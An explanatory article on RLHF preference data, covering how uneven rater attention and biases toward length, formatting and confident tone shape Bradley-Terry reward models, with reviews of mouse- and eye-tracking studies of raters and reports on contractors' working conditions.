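# Uneven attention among human preference raters: how it is detected and what it does to reward models

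## How preference labels train a reward model, and where attention enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce responses people prefer. Companies hire raters to compare or score the model's responses, then use those judgments to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any response a single score. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. Raters see only a small sample of what the language model can write, so the reward model's scores substitute for their judgments on the rest.

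This works as intended only if raters base their choices on reading both responses. They often do, but some raters take more care than others, and the same person may read a short answer to the end and skim a long one. Researchers call these differences uneven attention when they are systematic, between raters or between kinds of output. More data can partly make up for wrong labels that fall at random on good and bad responses alike. Uneven attention is more troublesome because it can correlate with features of the text, such as length, and a reward model can learn the resulting pattern in the labels.

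### From the rater's screen to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one of which a rater has marked as better. In the standard procedure described in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a laboratory fine-tunes a language model on high-quality example answers, then uses it to generate both responses. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), raters usually work from detailed instructions about which styles or values to prioritize. Many labeling interfaces ask for more than a choice, such as a rating of each response, but laboratories often reduce these ratings to one chosen and one rejected response, which discards the size of the gap between them. The resulting record doesn't show whether the rater considered the pair for ten minutes or clicked immediately.

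To get from choices to scores, most laboratories use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If responses A and B have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will choose each half the time. It predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time if A's score is 1 higher than B's, and 88% of the time if A's score is 2 higher. A's score minus B's equals the log odds of choosing A, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

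Training runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added output layer that returns one number. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) writes the quantity that training makes small as

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

averaged over all pairs, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve in the first formula. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin.

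Suppose the reward model currently scores response A one point above response B. Each rater's choice pushes the scores with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the other choice. A rater who chooses A therefore pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.27, and one who chooses B pushes them together with a force of 0.73. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the pushes total 19.7 in each direction and the margin stays at one point. If the raters split 50 to 50, the margin shrinks to zero, whatever the reason for the split. Training thus turns how often raters choose a response into a difference in score. Laboratories seldom collect a hundred votes on one pair, but a neural network pools evidence from many similar pairs. The model therefore learns from how often raters choose one kind of response over another, such as long over short or hedged over confident.

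*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the S-shaped curve corresponds to a particular random error in how raters perceive each response. This error follows a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided. The ordinary formula assumes that the error has the same spread for every rater and every pair. A rater who reads one pair closely and glances at the next breaks that assumption, so attention enters the mathematics through the spread of the error.

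In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* gives the reward that the algorithm works with as

$$r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

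Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the bracket measures how much likelier the response is under the tuned model than under the original. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that has become a hundred times likelier loses 0.46 points. The penalty limits how far the language model can drift, but it doesn't correct wrong scores because it has no term for the rater. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model, but Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that it keeps the same link between choices and differences in reward.

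### Four kinds of unevenness

The most familiar kind of uneven attention is between raters, as when one person checks the arithmetic in both responses and another picks whichever looks finished. If the careless raters choose at random, they pull every preference frequency toward 50%, which shrinks the margins between responses. A laboratory may be able to identify these raters, for example with planted test items, and drop or discount their labels.

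Dropping raters does not help when the same rater takes more care over some outputs than others. Xing argues that raters attend to what is easy to check, such as fluency, length, format and confidence, and can miss what takes slow thought to find. It takes almost no effort to judge a response that opens with gibberish, but even a conscientious rater may miss a false step in the ninth paragraph of a fluent one. Xing models this with an attention multiplier that varies from pair to pair. The best rater on a project can be uneven in this way, and ranking raters by overall accuracy will not reveal it.

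A score can also depend on who the rater thinks wrote the text. Comparison screens usually hide the source, but raters guess. They may then apply uneven standards as well as read with uneven attention, accepting a sentence in text that seems human but marking it down in text that seems machine-written. Sometimes the instructions encourage this. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that OpenAI has asked contractors to steer ChatGPT away from "AI-speak", which deliberately makes sounding like a machine count against a response. It is then hard to distinguish applying the criterion from prejudice about authorship.

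The remaining kind of unevenness is in how many labels each rater supplies. Training weights each label equally, so raters who label more have more influence on the reward model. Suppose a project has 100 raters, of whom 90 label 20 pairs each and 10 label 500 each. The ten busiest raters supply 5,000 of the 6,800 labels, or 74%. If they share a habit, such as favoring bullet points, the reward model will largely learn it, even though the other 90 raters may not have it. This can happen even when all 100 raters are perfectly attentive. Concentrating labels among a few raters magnifies any unevenness those raters have, and an average over raters will not show it unless each rater counts once.

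### One label, four causes

None of this is visible in a single label. Suppose a user asks for an eight-week training plan for a first ten-kilometre run. Response A, on the left of the screen, is a plain table. Response B, on the right, is longer and warmer and explains each week, but it increases the distance too quickly for a beginner. Four raters mark B as better.

Four raters choose B, and the dataset records their choices as four identical rows. The first reads neither response and clicks on the right-hand side out of habit. The second reads both and chooses B because she assumes the longer answer is more thorough, as most of her colleagues would. The third, who has run for years, sees that B's increases are steeper but prefers it because he values encouragement and quick progress. The fourth spends 15 minutes trying to work out whether B's increases are safe, can't settle it, and chooses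 B by a very small margin.

To tell these raters apart, a laboratory has to collect something more. The table sets out what three further checks would probably show.

| Why the rater marked B | Same pair later, sides swapped | Other raters on the same pair | More time, or a running coach's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless: clicked on the right | Marks A, which is now on the right | No help in explaining this choice | May change the choice, if the rater now reads |
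| Shared bias: took length for quality | Marks B again | Mostly mark B too | Changes little, unless the advice exposes the bias |
| Honest taste: wants encouragement | Marks B again | Divide, each sticking to a view | Changes nothing |
| Hard to judge: could not assess safety | Could go either way | Scatter, or fall back on appearance | Moves the choice toward A |

No single check distinguishes all four kinds of rater. Repeating the pair catches the careless clicker and perhaps the undecided rater, but the biased rater and the rater with a settled taste both pass. Asking other people is worse in one respect, because a shared bias looks like consensus. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a related difficulty in *Position*. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, and so will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". They disagree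 about what the question means and may not disagree about the responses. A clearer instruction would fix this, whereas a real conflict of values might call for different models for different users.

Xing separates comparisons that are hard because close, where the two responses are of nearly equal worth, from comparisons that are hard because hidden, where one is much better but the evidence takes effort to find. Both produce splits near 50 to 50, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives both a margin near zero. For the running plans, a margin near zero would be a mistake, since a beginner could get hurt. Ghafouri and colleagues add the case of a rater who must score a routine greeting and may have no preference at all, but still has to enter a number.

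### Who the raters are

Raters come from several pools. Research datasets often rely on crowdworkers, who do small tasks through an online marketplace. Unpaid visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, vote for the better of two language models' answers. The large laboratories buy much of their preference data from vendors, who recruit contractors. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) describes how Scale AI, an early vendor, began with many people who labelled text and images and gradually brought in better-paid contractors with doctorates or nursing degrees. A newer vendor, Mercor, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. In CBS News's *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, Mercor said that its AI training jobs pay $105 an hour on average; generalists who review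 and annotate output get $50.

The most detailed recent inside account of this work is Van Bergeijk's (2025) *'Heeaal leuke mensen! Haha!'*, a report for the Dutch weekly De Groene Amsterdammer. He took a job with Outlier, a platform that belongs to Scale AI, where he wrote prompts in Dutch, marked the better of two answers to each and gave reasons. He had to judge answers on seven dimensions, including truthfulness and long-windedness, using instructions that ran to dozens of pages. Outlier paid $30 an hour as long as he finished a task within twenty minutes. After that the rate fell by half. Doing the job properly took longer, he writes, so he rushed and often chose the easiest solution. For the first months nobody told him whether his work was any good. He also let ChatGPT do his tasks a few times, against the rules and without consequences.

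One reporter's experience cannot show how common this is, and his need for a story may have shaped his account. But the incentive is easy to check. A flat allowance of twenty minutes leaves more room for careful reading when answers are short and simple than when they are long or technical, so care will probably vary with the output. Van Bergeijk also cites a survey of 5,000 European data workers by Claartje ter Hoeven of Utrecht University, in which 73% did such work temporarily or only occasionally, while about 8% depended on it financially. If the dependent group also works the most hours, a minority may supply a large part of the labels, but the survey figures he gives do not establish this.

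Higher pay does not remove time pressure. A communications expert who rated outputs for a leading laboratory told Bianet for *Humans in the machine* that the client sharply cut the time for each task soon after she began, and that she and her colleagues were not paid for assignments that ran over. On OpenAI's Project Lily, which aims to reduce "AI-speak", contractors summarise what a real ChatGPT user wanted and rate several versions of the reply from one to seven. One contractor said the job pays more than $50 an hour and that the guidelines change often and have contradicted one another, International Business Times reports. In Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, a reviewer calls the work "very rote". A rater whose standards change in such a setting may simply be following revised guidelines.

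Some raters have stopped judging the responses. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology outlet 404 Media, found that vendors had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for handing their work to a chatbot. To catch this, reviewers look for repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast completion. Another contractor, who has trained models for various companies, told Cox that they either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or deliberately pick the worst output. Random choices weaken the preference signal, while consistently choosing the worst response reverses it. This account comes from one anonymous person, who doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

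### What laboratories still use raters for

Human preference is no longer the only source of reward. When a task has a checkable answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, software can verify the result or run tests. For other tasks, a second language model can act as judge. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verifier-based objectives alongside preference rewards. The change also affects human raters. Deccan Herald's *Over 200 Google staff who worked to improve AI system got fired* describes internal documents at GlobalLogic, the firm that handled rating work for Google, about tools that would rate chatbot responses automatically.

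Laboratories still pay for human judgement, although it is not cheap or quick to obtain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a handbook on the method, describes contracts under which a vendor delivers preference data in batches, typically over six weeks, and says few organisations have the capacity to make full use of the data. Slow feedback to the vendor makes it hard to improve collection while it is under way. The practice was still large in 2026. According to Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, OpenAI had hundreds of contractors on that project alone, and Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review to improve its models. According to an internal document that Cox saw for a later article, the workforce on some OpenAI projects exceeded ten thousand. These headcounts do not show what share of a model's training signal comes from people.

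Project Lily gives some idea of what laboratories still ask raters to judge. Its reviewers assess whether a reply answers the user, whether it flatters and whether its tone is right. They flag obvious factual errors but do not otherwise grade accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware. No program can test for condescension. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that automated judges do not avoid the problem either. They extend their argument to any setting that treats human judgements as ground truth, including model evaluation and constitutional AI, in which a language model judges responses against written principles.

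## What raters read: mouse and eye tracking of preference decisions

Researchers can record how raters read responses before choosing between them, either with an eye tracker in a laboratory or, less exactly, by tracking the mouse online. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues used mouse tracking to build PreferRead, a dataset of 1,000 preference pairs that records how three raters read each pair and what they chose.

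The researchers drew the pairs at random from the helpfulness part of a public dataset of assistant conversations that Anthropic released in 2022. They recruited 300 native English speakers through the crowdworking platform Prolific and paid each $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. The text was blurred except in a small window around the cursor, so participants had to move the mouse along the lines to read. The researchers asked them to read as normally as possible, read both responses carefully and go back to anything they liked.

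### From hovering to reading time

The program logs when the cursor enters and leaves each character. De Langis and colleagues add up the times for the characters in a word to get the length of each visit to that word. They discard visits shorter than 160 milliseconds, when the cursor was probably only passing through, and visits longer than four seconds, when the rater had probably stopped reading. A word's estimated reading time is the total length of its remaining visits over the whole trial. If the cursor rests on "marinade" for 300 milliseconds, later slides across it in 90 and then returns for 240, the estimate is 540 milliseconds.

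Psychologists had already found that tracking how people hover a mouse over text picks up much the same reading effects as eye tracking, though in studies where people read only a sentence or two. Even a perfect estimate of reading time would not show whether a rater approved of the text. In one PreferRead example, a user asks what to mix into beef patties. The first reply drifts into the claim that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon, and the second suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. One rater lingered on the weapon claim and then chose that reply, but the timing doesn't show whether the rater was amused or puzzled.

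The researchers dropped the 1.9% of trials in which a rater uncovered less than a tenth of the words. Some of these were probably accidental clicks, since the program didn't let raters go back. But the rule also removes trials in which raters chose without reading, so PreferRead covers only trials in which they read at least some of the text.

### Skipping and re-reading

On average, raters spent at least 160 milliseconds on 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of the words in the prompts. The remaining words count as uncovered, but raters did not simply ignore them. They may have read some in less time, and readers seldom stop on "a", "the" or the label that marks the assistant's turn.

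Raters rarely skipped words near the beginning of a response but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in responses they later rejected. They skipped an average of 21.71 words in rejected responses and 15.63 in chosen ones. The rejected responses were slightly shorter, at 130 words against 142, so length is unlikely to explain the difference. However, De Langis and colleagues do not define a skipped word. Coverage of 55% would leave about 60 words uncovered in a response of typical length, so their count of skipped words must follow a stricter rule. The comparison between chosen and rejected responses is therefore safer to rely on than either number alone.

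Raters re-read at least one section in 54% of trials. The researchers counted a section as re-read when a rater left it and later returned, ignoring stays of less than a second. Raters re-read the response they chose in 38.4% of cases, the one they rejected in 25.4%, and the prompt in 26.1%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% ended on the chosen response, which looks like a final check before submitting. Most people re-read in some of their ten trials but not all. Re-reading was no more common when the two responses were more similar, as measured by a language model.

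In 17.73% of cases the rater's path looped back and forth between the two responses. The researchers randomised which response appeared on which side, and raters showed no preference for the first or the second, so this group did not include many people who clicked on one side out of habit.

### Reading and agreement

PreferRead's raters agreed with each other only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Their choices matched the original Anthropic labels 59% of the time, close to the 63% agreement that Anthropic's researchers reported with their own raters.

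De Langis and colleagues tested whether reading behavior was related to agreement by comparing raters who agreed on an item with raters who did not. Those who disagreed read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, took slightly longer paths between the sections, and were more likely to loop. Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed. Coverage was nearly the same, averaging 0.58 for raters who agreed and 0.57 for those who disagreed.

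People probably take one last look at their favourite when a decision is easy and switch repeatedly when it is difficult. This would explain why the results for re-reading and path length look contradictory, given that every return to a section lengthens the path. An eye-tracking experiment with images, *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. Thirty people each saw 60 pairs of AI-generated pictures, shown side by side with a prompt, and reported how confident they were in each choice. They switched between the pictures 0.38 times a second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times a second when it was high. The number of switches separated confident choices from uncertain ones with 66% accuracy, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing "uncertain".

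So a slow rater who keeps re-reading is more likely to be struggling with a hard pair than to be careless. Discarding such labels as unreliable would mostly remove comparisons between closely matched responses. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging raters who re-read repeatedly as possibly unsure, and abnormally fast ones as possibly low in quality. Speed seems the more promising sign of carelessness, although they did not test whether fast labels are worse.

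The researchers measured agreement, and raters who all stop reading before the same false claim will agree. The coverage result therefore gives only limited support to their conclusion that skimming does not necessarily harm annotation quality. A test of quality would need pairs whose better response is known in advance, including some with the decisive evidence near the end.

### Does skipping lead to rejection, or follow from it?

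De Langis and colleagues conjecture that raters recognise a poor response early and see no need to finish it. If so, the skipping is harmless, because the label would have been the same. But a rater might also stop because she is tired or faces a dense block of text, and then reject the response because she never reached its best part. The label would then partly reflect how far she read, and a reward model trained on many such labels would learn to favour responses that put their strengths first. A rater may also reread the response she has already chosen to check it, which adds to its reading time without affecting the choice.

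PreferRead cannot separate these explanations because the researchers observed reading and did not manipulate it. The timing of gaze in the experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues offers some evidence. Participants looked about equally at the two pictures until roughly a second before they pressed the key. Their gaze then shifted towards the picture they were about to choose, which held about 80% of it at the moment of decision. Decisions took 11 seconds on average, and where participants looked first did not predict what they chose. This timing fits a preference that forms first and then directs the gaze, though the last looks could still influence the choice.

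Experiments that steer people's gaze are better evidence. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* describes one in which participants had to shift their gaze towards one of two faces more often than the other. Preference for that face rose by about 10%, whereas longer viewing without a shift of gaze had no such effect. Viewing time does seem to matter for food and works of art. *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices* reports that people were 6 to 11% more likely to choose an item they had seen for 900 milliseconds than one they had seen for 300. In *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, Le Pelley and Newell (2026) used prompts timed to the eye movements of 217 people who were choosing between a sure payment and a gamble. Participants valued 100 certain points as highly as an even chance of 266 when the prompts drew their gaze to the gamble, and as highly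 as an even chance of 283 when the prompts drew it to the sure payment.

Some researchers doubt that looking at an option makes people like it. *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias* cites studies in which people looked more at the item they picked even when the task was to pick the one they did not want. This would mean that gaze follows the demands of the task. Bhatnagar and Orquin (2020) still described causality as an open question when they set out to pool 18 articles in *A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice*.

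The experiments that steer gaze make a small causal effect of gaze on choice plausible, at least between options that are close in value. It is less clear how far this applies to text. A person can take in a face or a snack at a glance, and looking longer adds little information, but the end of a response may contain its only mistake or its only useful advice. A rater who skipped the end would then overrate a response that ends badly and underrate one that ends well, so the effect on the label would depend on what the rater missed.

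An experiment could settle much of this. *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* describes a design in which participants had to look at one randomly chosen item for at least 800 milliseconds and the other for at least 200 before both disappeared and they had to choose. A version for preference pairs could require raters to uncover the last third of one randomly chosen response before answering. If that response then wins more often than among raters who read freely, reading affects choice. Researchers could also move a known error from the first paragraph to the last and count how many raters still penalise it.

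The existing PreferRead data allow some progress. Three people read every response, so an analyst can compare those who finished it with those who stopped early. If the early stoppers reject it more often, the quality of the text alone cannot explain the difference, because everyone had the same text, but their tastes may still differ. It would also help to check whether raters abandon the first response they open before seeing the second, when they have nothing to compare it with.

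### How far the results travel

PreferRead's texts are short and old. The researchers left out the longest tenth of the items to avoid burdening participants, which removed the responses that raters would be most tempted to skip through. The longest remaining response has 338 words. Language models wrote all the responses in 2022 or earlier, and current assistants do not usually make mistakes as obvious as recommending mayonnaise as a weapon. When both answers are competent, a rater is less likely to spot the worse one from its opening lines.

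The blur also changes how people read. In a pilot study, 20 of 68 participants commented on the mouse tracking. Eight liked it, some because the small window helped them concentrate, and seven complained that it slowed them down. A rater who can see only a few words at a time cannot take in a table or a bulleted list at a glance, so PreferRead probably understates the effect of formatting. The sessions were also only ten pairs long, far shorter than a contractor's shift. It is hard to say whether raters on a normal screen skip more or less than these did.

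Two other studies use different equipment and texts. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people with a laboratory eye tracker. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked crowdworkers' mouse movements, and used webcams to track their eyes, while the workers questioned much newer models.

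| | De Langis and colleagues | Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 300 crowdworkers | 24 people with at least a master's degree | 59 crowdworkers |
| Material | 1,000 pairs from 2022 | 360 pairs from a volunteer project | 695 comparisons of recent models |
| Display | Both responses, blurred | One response at a time | Both responses, ordinary text |
| Preferred responses | Fewer words skipped, more re-reading | Less time per word | More time, read further |
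| Used to predict choices? | No | No | Yes |

### One response at a time

The texts in OASST-ETC come from OpenAssistant, a project in which volunteers wrote and ranked conversations. For each of 360 prompts, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues selected the two responses furthest apart in the volunteers' ranking. A participant read the prompt, read and rated each response on a separate screen, and then picked one. Participants could skip up to 15 of their 45 prompts if they felt they knew too little about the subject, an option commercial raters may not have.

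In OASST-ETC, readers spent longer on each word of the rejected responses and returned to the words more often. The differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. In PreferRead, the chosen response got more attention, but the two studies used different measures, so their results may not conflict. Time per word can be high in a response that people read slowly and abandon early. The preferred responses in OASST-ETC were also much longer, and readers may spend less time on each word of a long text.

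A bigger obstacle to using these results as evidence about choice is that "preferred" and "rejected" refer to the volunteers' ranking. The participants' own choices matched it only 58% of the time, and in one of the eight groups only 42%. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues kept the original labels because developers would train on them, which is reasonable for that purpose. The study therefore shows that people read text the volunteers ranked low somewhat differently, but it doesn't show whether they also read text they reject themselves differently.

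It does help interpret PreferRead's coverage. The participants were well educated and their texts averaged only 58 words, yet their eyes did not stop on about half the words. Mouse coverage of 55% is therefore not evidence that the raters were careless.

### Newer models and ordinary screens

In a study by Chang and colleagues, workers chose a topic they wanted to know more about and asked at least three questions of randomly selected models, including DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 695 tasks, two answers appeared side by side and the worker marked the better one. Software recorded the mouse position and estimated gaze position about ten times a second.

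As in PreferRead, readers gave most attention to the early part of a response, and more so when the response was long. They also went through the left-hand response faster than the right-hand one. These are averages over people who read differently. Some read steadily to the end, some went partway and turned back, and some barely read the response at all. The last group was probably larger at first, because the researchers removed 24 of the 83 workers after checking how much of the text they had looked at and how well they had summarised the conversation.

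When the text is not blurred, mouse position is an inconsistent measure of where raters are reading. It was only weakly related to gaze when responses were short, because people can read a short text without touching the mouse. Raters had to scroll through longer responses, and their mouse and gaze then moved together.

Reading behavior predicted which response a person preferred somewhat better than the text alone did. Small language models trained on the text of the new comparisons predicted the workers' choices with about 55% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without training, managed 53%. Chang and colleagues then trained a random forest, a classifier that pools many decision trees, on features such as time spent on each response and the furthest character reached. It scored 64%, but they had picked its 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons on which they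 later tested it, which inflates the score. A fairer figure is the 61% it scored with every feature left in. The text-only models had only a few hundred examples to learn from, so a better-trained one might narrow the gap.

The improvement is worth taking seriously, but part of it may come from where workers looked after they had decided. The researchers tried to exclude the time workers spent marking their preference, but could not exclude the time between deciding and clicking. This doesn't matter for predicting a choice. It does matter for using the same signals to find careless labels, because attentive raters and many hasty ones read further in the response they like.

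Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with direct preference optimisation, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the answers from 1 to 10. Predictions from text raised the average score by 0.12, and predictions from mouse features without gaze raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze made the predictions more accurate but reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam estimates are noisy. Predicting workers' choices more accurately evidently does not always improve the training signal. The classifier also requires data on how a person read a response in order to score it, so it cannot replace an ordinary reward model.

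One way around this is to have a program predict how people would read. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) predicts a reading time for every word, spreads it over the neighbouring words, and feeds the result to a reward model along with the text. On OpenAssistant data, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 74.7% in one setting and from 70.3% to 71.9% in another. The baseline already used predicted gaze, so these gains show the effect of spreading the times, not of adding gaze to text. Simulated reading is also a poor substitute for real reading. On the items that all three assigned readers in OASST-ETC had judged, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found clear differences between preferred and rejected responses in real eye movements and none in simulated ones. The approach can't detect uneven attention, because the program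 computes reading times from the text and gives the same ones whether a rater studied both responses or opened neither.

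## Which outputs raters favour: confidence, length, format and authorship

Records of reading show which parts of a response a rater looked at, but not which of its qualities influenced the rater's vote. To find out, researchers can vary one quality and see whether the ratings change, or estimate each quality's effect from a large number of votes.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early experiment on tone, reported in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They suspected that raters judge a response more by how fluent and sophisticated it sounds than by whether it is true. They had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer "how to" questions in different tones, and recruited crowdworkers through Prolific to judge the results.

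### Errors in confident text

One study first examined what an overall quality score captures. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 responses for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, wandering off topic or stating something false. Another group scored the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals had the largest effect, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects.

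That result could mean that raters notice false statements but don't mind them much, or that they don't notice them. To find out which, Hosking and colleagues put hidden instructions in front of requests to the models. These asked for a cautious answer, as if the model were unfamiliar with the topic, an authoritative answer, simple language, or technical language. A control version added nothing. Separate groups of raters scored the quality of the resulting 1,500 responses, flagged their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they sounded. Since the instructions might change how many errors the models actually made, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

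The table gives the share of responses with an error, leaving out responses in which the model refused to answer.

| Hidden instruction | Factual error: raters | Factual error: authors | Misrepresents request: raters | Misrepresents request: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

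As the text became more assertive, the authors found more factual errors and the raters flagged fewer. In cautious text, the raters flagged errors a little over half as often as the authors did, but in assertive text they did so only about a tenth as often. The cautious responses were probably more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Difficult language had no comparable effect. Raters flagged factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded responses and 4.4% of the technical ones, while the authors found them in 25.0% and 18.6%.

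The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain. Three hundred examples spread over five versions leave about 60 for each, so the 12.5% for cautious text is probably based on about six responses. The researchers also knew what they were testing and concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide for a few doubtful cases to explain.

Assertiveness also correlated with quality scores at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. This may be because good answers strike readers as more assertive, not because a confident tone raises the score. The hidden instructions are better evidence of the effect of tone. Cautious responses got the worst scores, while assertive ones did only slightly better than the control, which suggests that raters penalise hedging more than they reward confidence.

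### Why attentive raters miss errors

These raters passed the usual test of attention. Some pairs contained a response that the same model had written for a different request, and raters scored it below its partner more than 97% of the time. A rater can spot such a mismatch from the opening line, as when a recipe appears in place of a news summary. A wrong date in a news summary is harder to catch because it looks just like a right one, so the rater has to doubt it before looking it up.

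The instructions for flagging errors told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair, a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair must have taken less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read the request and two responses, judge each response on at least seven kinds of error and score its quality. Two or three web searches would have used up most of that time.

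Agreement between raters fits this explanation. It was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Anyone who reads a refusal recognises it, but a rater who looks up a claim will often disagree with one who doesn't.

The mismatched responses also showed a halo effect. Raters marked them down for factual errors and self-contradiction, although a response written for another request should be about as accurate as any other. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression of a response, which then influences their answers to the detailed questions. Splitting "quality" into separate criteria is therefore only a partial remedy, because a rater who likes the tone may tick "no factual errors" without checking.

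In a more recent study, raters also passed attention checks but strongly favoured a surface feature, length. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten AI agents each train a chat model, then invited visitors to compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one answer was off topic, and the researchers discarded votes cast too fast for the voter to have read both answers. The longer answer still won 72% of decisive votes. Attention checks can screen out people who don't read at all, but they don't show what the remaining voters base their choices on.

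### Length and formatting

The 72% overstates raters' preference for length itself, because some of the weaker models gave very short answers. The median answer from one of them was 61 tokens, or word pieces. Its agent then retrained it with access to the votes, and the median rose to 508 tokens. Even after a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, the model's rating rose from 207 points below a reference model's to 35 points below, so some of the longer answers must have been better.

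Other datasets show a smaller raw preference for longer responses. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, people chose the longer one in 60.2% of comparisons, and language-model judges chose it in 64.9%. The human preference was especially strong in Hindi.

Comparing answers to the same prompt and controlling for which model wrote them removes some of the difference in quality. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, did this with PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, and the same increase in lists and headings with a rating 1.93 points higher. Refusal language was associated with a rating 2.14 points lower. The typical response had only 57 words, so many of the longer ones may just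 have been less cursory. Before they started, participants rated the importance of factual answers at 89 out of 100 on average, but the survey did not ask them about length.

The largest recent analysis uses votes from Compar:IA, a website run by the French government where visitors compare two anonymous models. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 137,113 votes and added a term for each difference in presentation:

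$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(r_A - r_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \Delta_f\right)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two language models, $\Delta_f$ is how much more of feature $f$ answer A has, in standard deviations, and $\gamma_f$ is the weight of that feature. Each additional standard deviation of feature $f$ multiplies answer A's odds of winning by $e^{\gamma_f}$.

| Feature | Change in odds, formatting features only | Change in odds, with length and wording added |
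|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Length | not included | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | not included | +16.8% |

These effects are modest for any single vote. If two models are equally good, an 11% increase in one model's odds raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. But the effects add up over a leaderboard. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting alone, one heavily formatted Mistral model dropped from third place to twenty-fourth.

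Length, lists and bold text tend to occur together, so no regression can cleanly separate their effects. The estimates also vary between arenas. In the first round of voting studied by Huang and colleagues, lists and bold text had clear effects and the effect of length was uncertain. In the second round, the effect of bold text disappeared and the effect of length more than doubled. Arena.ai, the leaderboard that grew out of Chatbot Arena, published a substantial weight for length in 2024 and very small weights for lists and bold text. It has adjusted for all three by default since May 2025.

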